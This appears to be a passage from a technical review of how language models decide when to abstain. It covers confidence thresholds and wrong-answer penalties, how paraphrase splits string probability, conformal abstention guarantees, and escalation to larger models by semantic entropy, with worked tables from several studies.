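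At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint lists 2, but its formula gives 3.) In the earlier example, an answer has a calibrated class probability of 0.9, split equally among three wordings. Answering would earn an average of (0.9 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.6 points. A system that measures confidence by the probability of one string gets 0.3, so it abstains and forgoes those points.

Wrongly merging answers causes the opposite error. On questions like the earlier one, where merging "Paris" with "Rome" raised the measured confidence from 50% to 90%, the system would answer with only a 50% chance of being right and lose an average of one point. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges both risks in its own grouping of answers. At this threshold, abstaining needlessly loses at most 1 point on average and answering wrongly loses up to 3, so a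 bad merge can lower the score more than a bad split.

Lowering the threshold for every question does not fix the string score, because questions differ in how many natural wordings their answers have. Suppose question 1 has the 0.9 answer, and question 2 has an answer with class probability 0.4 and only one wording. The table gives the expected points under four rules.

| Rule | Question 1 | Question 2 | Total |
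|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability above 0.75 | 0.6 | abstains | 0.6 |
| String probability above 0.75 | abstains | abstains | 0 |
| String probability above 0.35 | abstains | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| String probability above 0.25 | 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.8 |

The string score ranks the two questions in the wrong order, so any threshold low enough to accept the well-known answer also accepts the weak one. A rule based on the string score does best here by abstaining on both questions.

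Kalai and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem by leaving the choice to the model. The prompt gives a threshold t, the model either answers or abstains, and the tester counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at several values of t. Kalai and colleagues point out that the tester then does not have to deal with the exponentially many ways to phrase a correct response. The grader still has to recognize those phrasings.

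### Answering only when two samples agree

In the final version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested a simple abstention rule on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each of four models answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system gave the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise.

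The next table compares this rule with the models' ordinary behaviour when the prompt did not mention scoring. Figures are percentages of all questions, calculated from the published scores, and could be off by a point or two because of rounding. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers.

| Model | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, with rule | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
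| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 70 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 56 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 96 | 51 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67 | 54 | 30 | 20 |

The rule removed many errors but also lowered each model's rate of right answers by 3 to 13 points. When the prompt stated the scoring, the rule improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the rule, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

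A rule like this would lose many more right answers if it compared strings. When a model gives the right answer with probability 0.9, two samples both contain it 81% of the time. If that answer has three equally likely wordings, two samples contain the same wording of it only 3 × 0.3² = 27% of the time. Having the model judge consistency presumably avoided much of this loss, but Kalai and colleagues do not report an exact-match version for comparison.

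### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

A threshold derived from costs works only if a confidence of 0.75 really means a 75% chance of being right. Conformal abstention does not need this assumption, because it chooses the threshold from questions with known answers. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, start by running the system on n such questions and recording a confidence score for each answer. For each possible threshold, they count the wrong answers that the system would have given. They then pick the lowest threshold at which

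(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 99 examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most four wrong answers. With fewer than 19 examples no threshold qualifies, so the system abstains on everything.

If new questions come from the same source as the examples, the probability that the system gives a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over possible sets of examples. This holds for any score, even a random one, so surface-form competition cannot invalidate the guarantee. It can, however, reduce coverage. If wrong answers with one wording score higher than right answers with many wordings, a threshold high enough to exclude the wrong answers also excludes the right ones.

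The extra 1 in the formula matters when there are few examples. In one experiment with a 5% limit and ten examples, a string threshold chosen without the extra 1 let through wrong answers on 7.7% of test questions.

### Coverage with string scores and meaning scores

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared the two kinds of score using Google's Gemini Pro. The string score was the log-probability of the model's answer at temperature zero. For the meaning score, they drew ten more answers and asked the model how many meant the same as the temperature-zero answer. They then averaged the possible counts, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

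The tests used TriviaQA, where answers are short, and Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. In one puzzle, the reference answer is "1pm to 4pm", but the model wrote a paragraph going through the person's day. The table shows average results with the largest sets of labelled examples, 3,200 for the puzzles and 800 for TriviaQA. The last column is the error rate divided by coverage.

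| Questions and error limit | Score | Coverage | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | String | 78.1% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Meaning | 88.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | String | 38.6% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Meaning | 66.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | String | 62.9% | 14.3% | 22.7% |
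| TriviaQA, 20% | Meaning | 88.5% | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | String | 45.6% | 6.2% | 13.6% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Meaning | 34.7% | 7.1% | 20.5% |

Both scores kept errors within the limit every time, as the theory predicts, but the share of questions the system answered differed widely between them. On the puzzles with a 5% limit, that share was 28 percentage points higher with the meaning score than with the other score. On TriviaQA, it was 26 points higher at the looser limit and 11 points lower at the stricter one.

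The reversal on TriviaQA probably comes from wrong answers that never vary. With a simpler version of the meaning score, which counts matching answers, the system answered no TriviaQA questions under the 10% limit. Even when it answered only if all ten samples matched the first answer, it must have been wrong on about a tenth of all questions. String probability evidently separates some of these errors from right answers, which agreement cannot do.

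The results for long answers fit the theory of divided probability, but they don't show that it is the cause. For the puzzles with a 10% limit, the typical string threshold was a log-probability of about −27, or one chance in several hundred billion, which is too small to read as a degree of confidence. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that the raw log-probability always did at least as well as the log-probability divided by length. But the meaning score also uses ten extra samples, which could improve it even if every answer had only one wording. Counting exact matches among the same ten samples would have separated the two effects.

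Paraphrase also affects the guarantee by making answers harder to grade. In a check of 100 puzzle answers, a common word-overlap score misjudged 45, while a language model comparing meanings misjudged 4. The researchers used the language model as the grader and calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points above the measured one. The 3.5% error rate in the table could therefore be as high as 8.5%, which is over the 5% limit.

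The guarantee also fails if the kind of question changes. A string threshold near −27, fitted to long answers, would accept almost any short answer, right or wrong. One protection is Dixon's rule of declining cases outside the validated range.

### Limiting errors among the questions answered

The 2024 method limits wrong answers as a share of all questions. By this measure, a system that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of 5%, even though half the answers its users receive are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the share of given answers that are right is more useful, since users can see whether the system has answered. In the table above, the string score met its 5% limit on the puzzles, but 9.8% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

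Several later methods limit the error rate among answered questions instead. *COIN* (2025) chooses a threshold that keeps this rate below a set level with high probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does the same for any uncertainty score, using upper confidence bounds on the error rate calculated from labelled examples.

Such a bound can require many examples. To be 95% confident that a single fixed threshold has an error rate of at most 5%, a developer needs 59 accepted examples with no errors, or 93 with one error. If a string score ranks even a few wrong answers near the top, the developer needs more examples or a stricter threshold. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) aims for a less conservative threshold, using a guarantee that holds in the limit as the number of examples grows.

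A system can also return several possible answers instead of abstaining. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) groups sampled answers by meaning and ranks the groups by probability. Each labelled question gets a score equal to the total probability of the groups ranked above the group that matches the reference answer. If the groups have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the third matches, the score is 0.8. If no group matches, the score is 1, and no selection of the sampled answers can include the right one. The score would also be 1 if the right answer appeared only as a paraphrase that the matching rule failed to recognize.

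### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also build the threshold into a model by penalizing wrong answers during training. A penalty of λ points corresponds to a threshold of λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 1 teaches the model to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that each fixed penalty gives only one balance between accuracy and coverage. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, how the model divides probability among wordings does not directly affect it.

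Some training methods still use a string score. *CalibraRL* (2026) measures confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a reply, which needs no extra samples. Averaging softens the penalty for varied wording, but it can hide uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model gives each of two cities a probability of 0.5. A one-token reply naming either city has a confidence of 0.5. If the model puts the name in a ten-token sentence whose other nine tokens each have a probability of 1, the confidence rises to 0.95. A threshold of 0.75 would accept the sentence and reject the single word, though both have the same chance of being right.

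### Passing uncertain questions to a larger model

When its confidence is low, a system can also pass the question to a larger, more expensive model. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (October 2026) tested whether semantic entropy could be used to decide when to do this. They divided the entropy by its maximum, so it ran from 0, when all the samples agree, to 1, when no two agree.

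During development, they asked a model for the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented details, such as the wrong region or false statistics. The entailment model put these answers in separate groups because the short answer did not imply the extra claims, and the normalized entropy reached 1.0. Any threshold below 1.0 would have passed the question on, even though almost all the samples agreed on the capital.

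Pishehvar and colleagues fixed the problem by extracting a short answer from each reply before grouping. This suits a system that shows users only the short answer. If users see the full reply, the invented details are real errors, and extraction hides them. The case comes from the paper's debugging log, so it is evidence that such mistakes happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

The same log records a second grouping fault. Adding the question to each answer, as Kuhn and colleagues did, made the entailment model reject pairs of nearly identical answers. Removing the question solved the problem.

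*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses the same question in an invented example of the opposite mistake. Nine of ten sampled answers are Sydney, and the uncertainty is 0.55, just below the abstention threshold of 0.58, so the system gives the wrong answer. The paper proposes adjusting for the quality of the groups, which raises the uncertainty to 0.62, and the system abstains.

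With the extraction step in place, Pishehvar and colleagues tested Google's 1- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models on 250 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.647 for the average log-probability of its tokens. When the system sent the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model, its accuracy was 52.8%. Sending the same number at random gave 43.5%, and using the large model for every problem gave 48.4%.

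The token score came from a single worked solution and the entropy from the final answers of ten solutions. The difference between 0.871 and 0.647 therefore does not measure the effect of paraphrase, because the two scores differed in much more than whether they grouped wordings.

A high AUROC for semantic entropy can also reflect only how hard the questions are. This was apparently the case on a set of made-up arithmetic problems, where semantic entropy scored 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, while a count of digits and operations in the question scored 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, difficulty, estimated from the number of steps in the reference solution, scored only 0.649, so the entropy added information there.

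Sampling was expensive as well. If an answer costs 1 unit from the small model and 12 from the large one, drawing ten samples and passing some questions to the large model cost 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for always using the large model. With five samples, the AUROC was about the same, and the system could match or beat the large model's accuracy for 9.8 to 11.6 units.

### From AUROC to decisions about abstaining

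None of these trials varied only the number of wordings and measured how often a system abstained. The evidence that paraphrase distorts abstention therefore comes largely from improvements in AUROC, such as the one from grouping answers by meaning in the *Nature* trial of semantic entropy. A higher AUROC usually lets a system answer more questions at a given error rate, but it does not determine how many the system answers at any particular threshold.

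Suppose two scores each rank ten answers, five right and five wrong. The first puts three right answers at the top, then all five wrong ones, then the other two right ones. The second puts two wrong answers at the top, then all five right ones, then the other three wrong ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.6. A system allowed no errors could answer three questions with the first score and none with the second.

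Agnimo and colleagues also used a measure closer to abstention. They rejected the most uncertain answers first and tracked the average quality of the rest as the share rejected rose from none to all. They then divided each uncertainty score's improvement over random rejection by the improvement from a perfect ranking, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This measure still averages over every rejection rate, and the 46 scores they compared differ in many ways besides whether they group paraphrases.

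A direct test could use the short-answer and full-sentence prompts of Nakkiran and colleagues, since base models' confidence in meanings stayed calibrated under both. A researcher could set a string threshold and a class threshold on the short answers, apply both to the full sentences, and record coverage and error. If splitting probability across paraphrases causes needless abstention, coverage should fall sharply under the string threshold but stay about the same under the class threshold.
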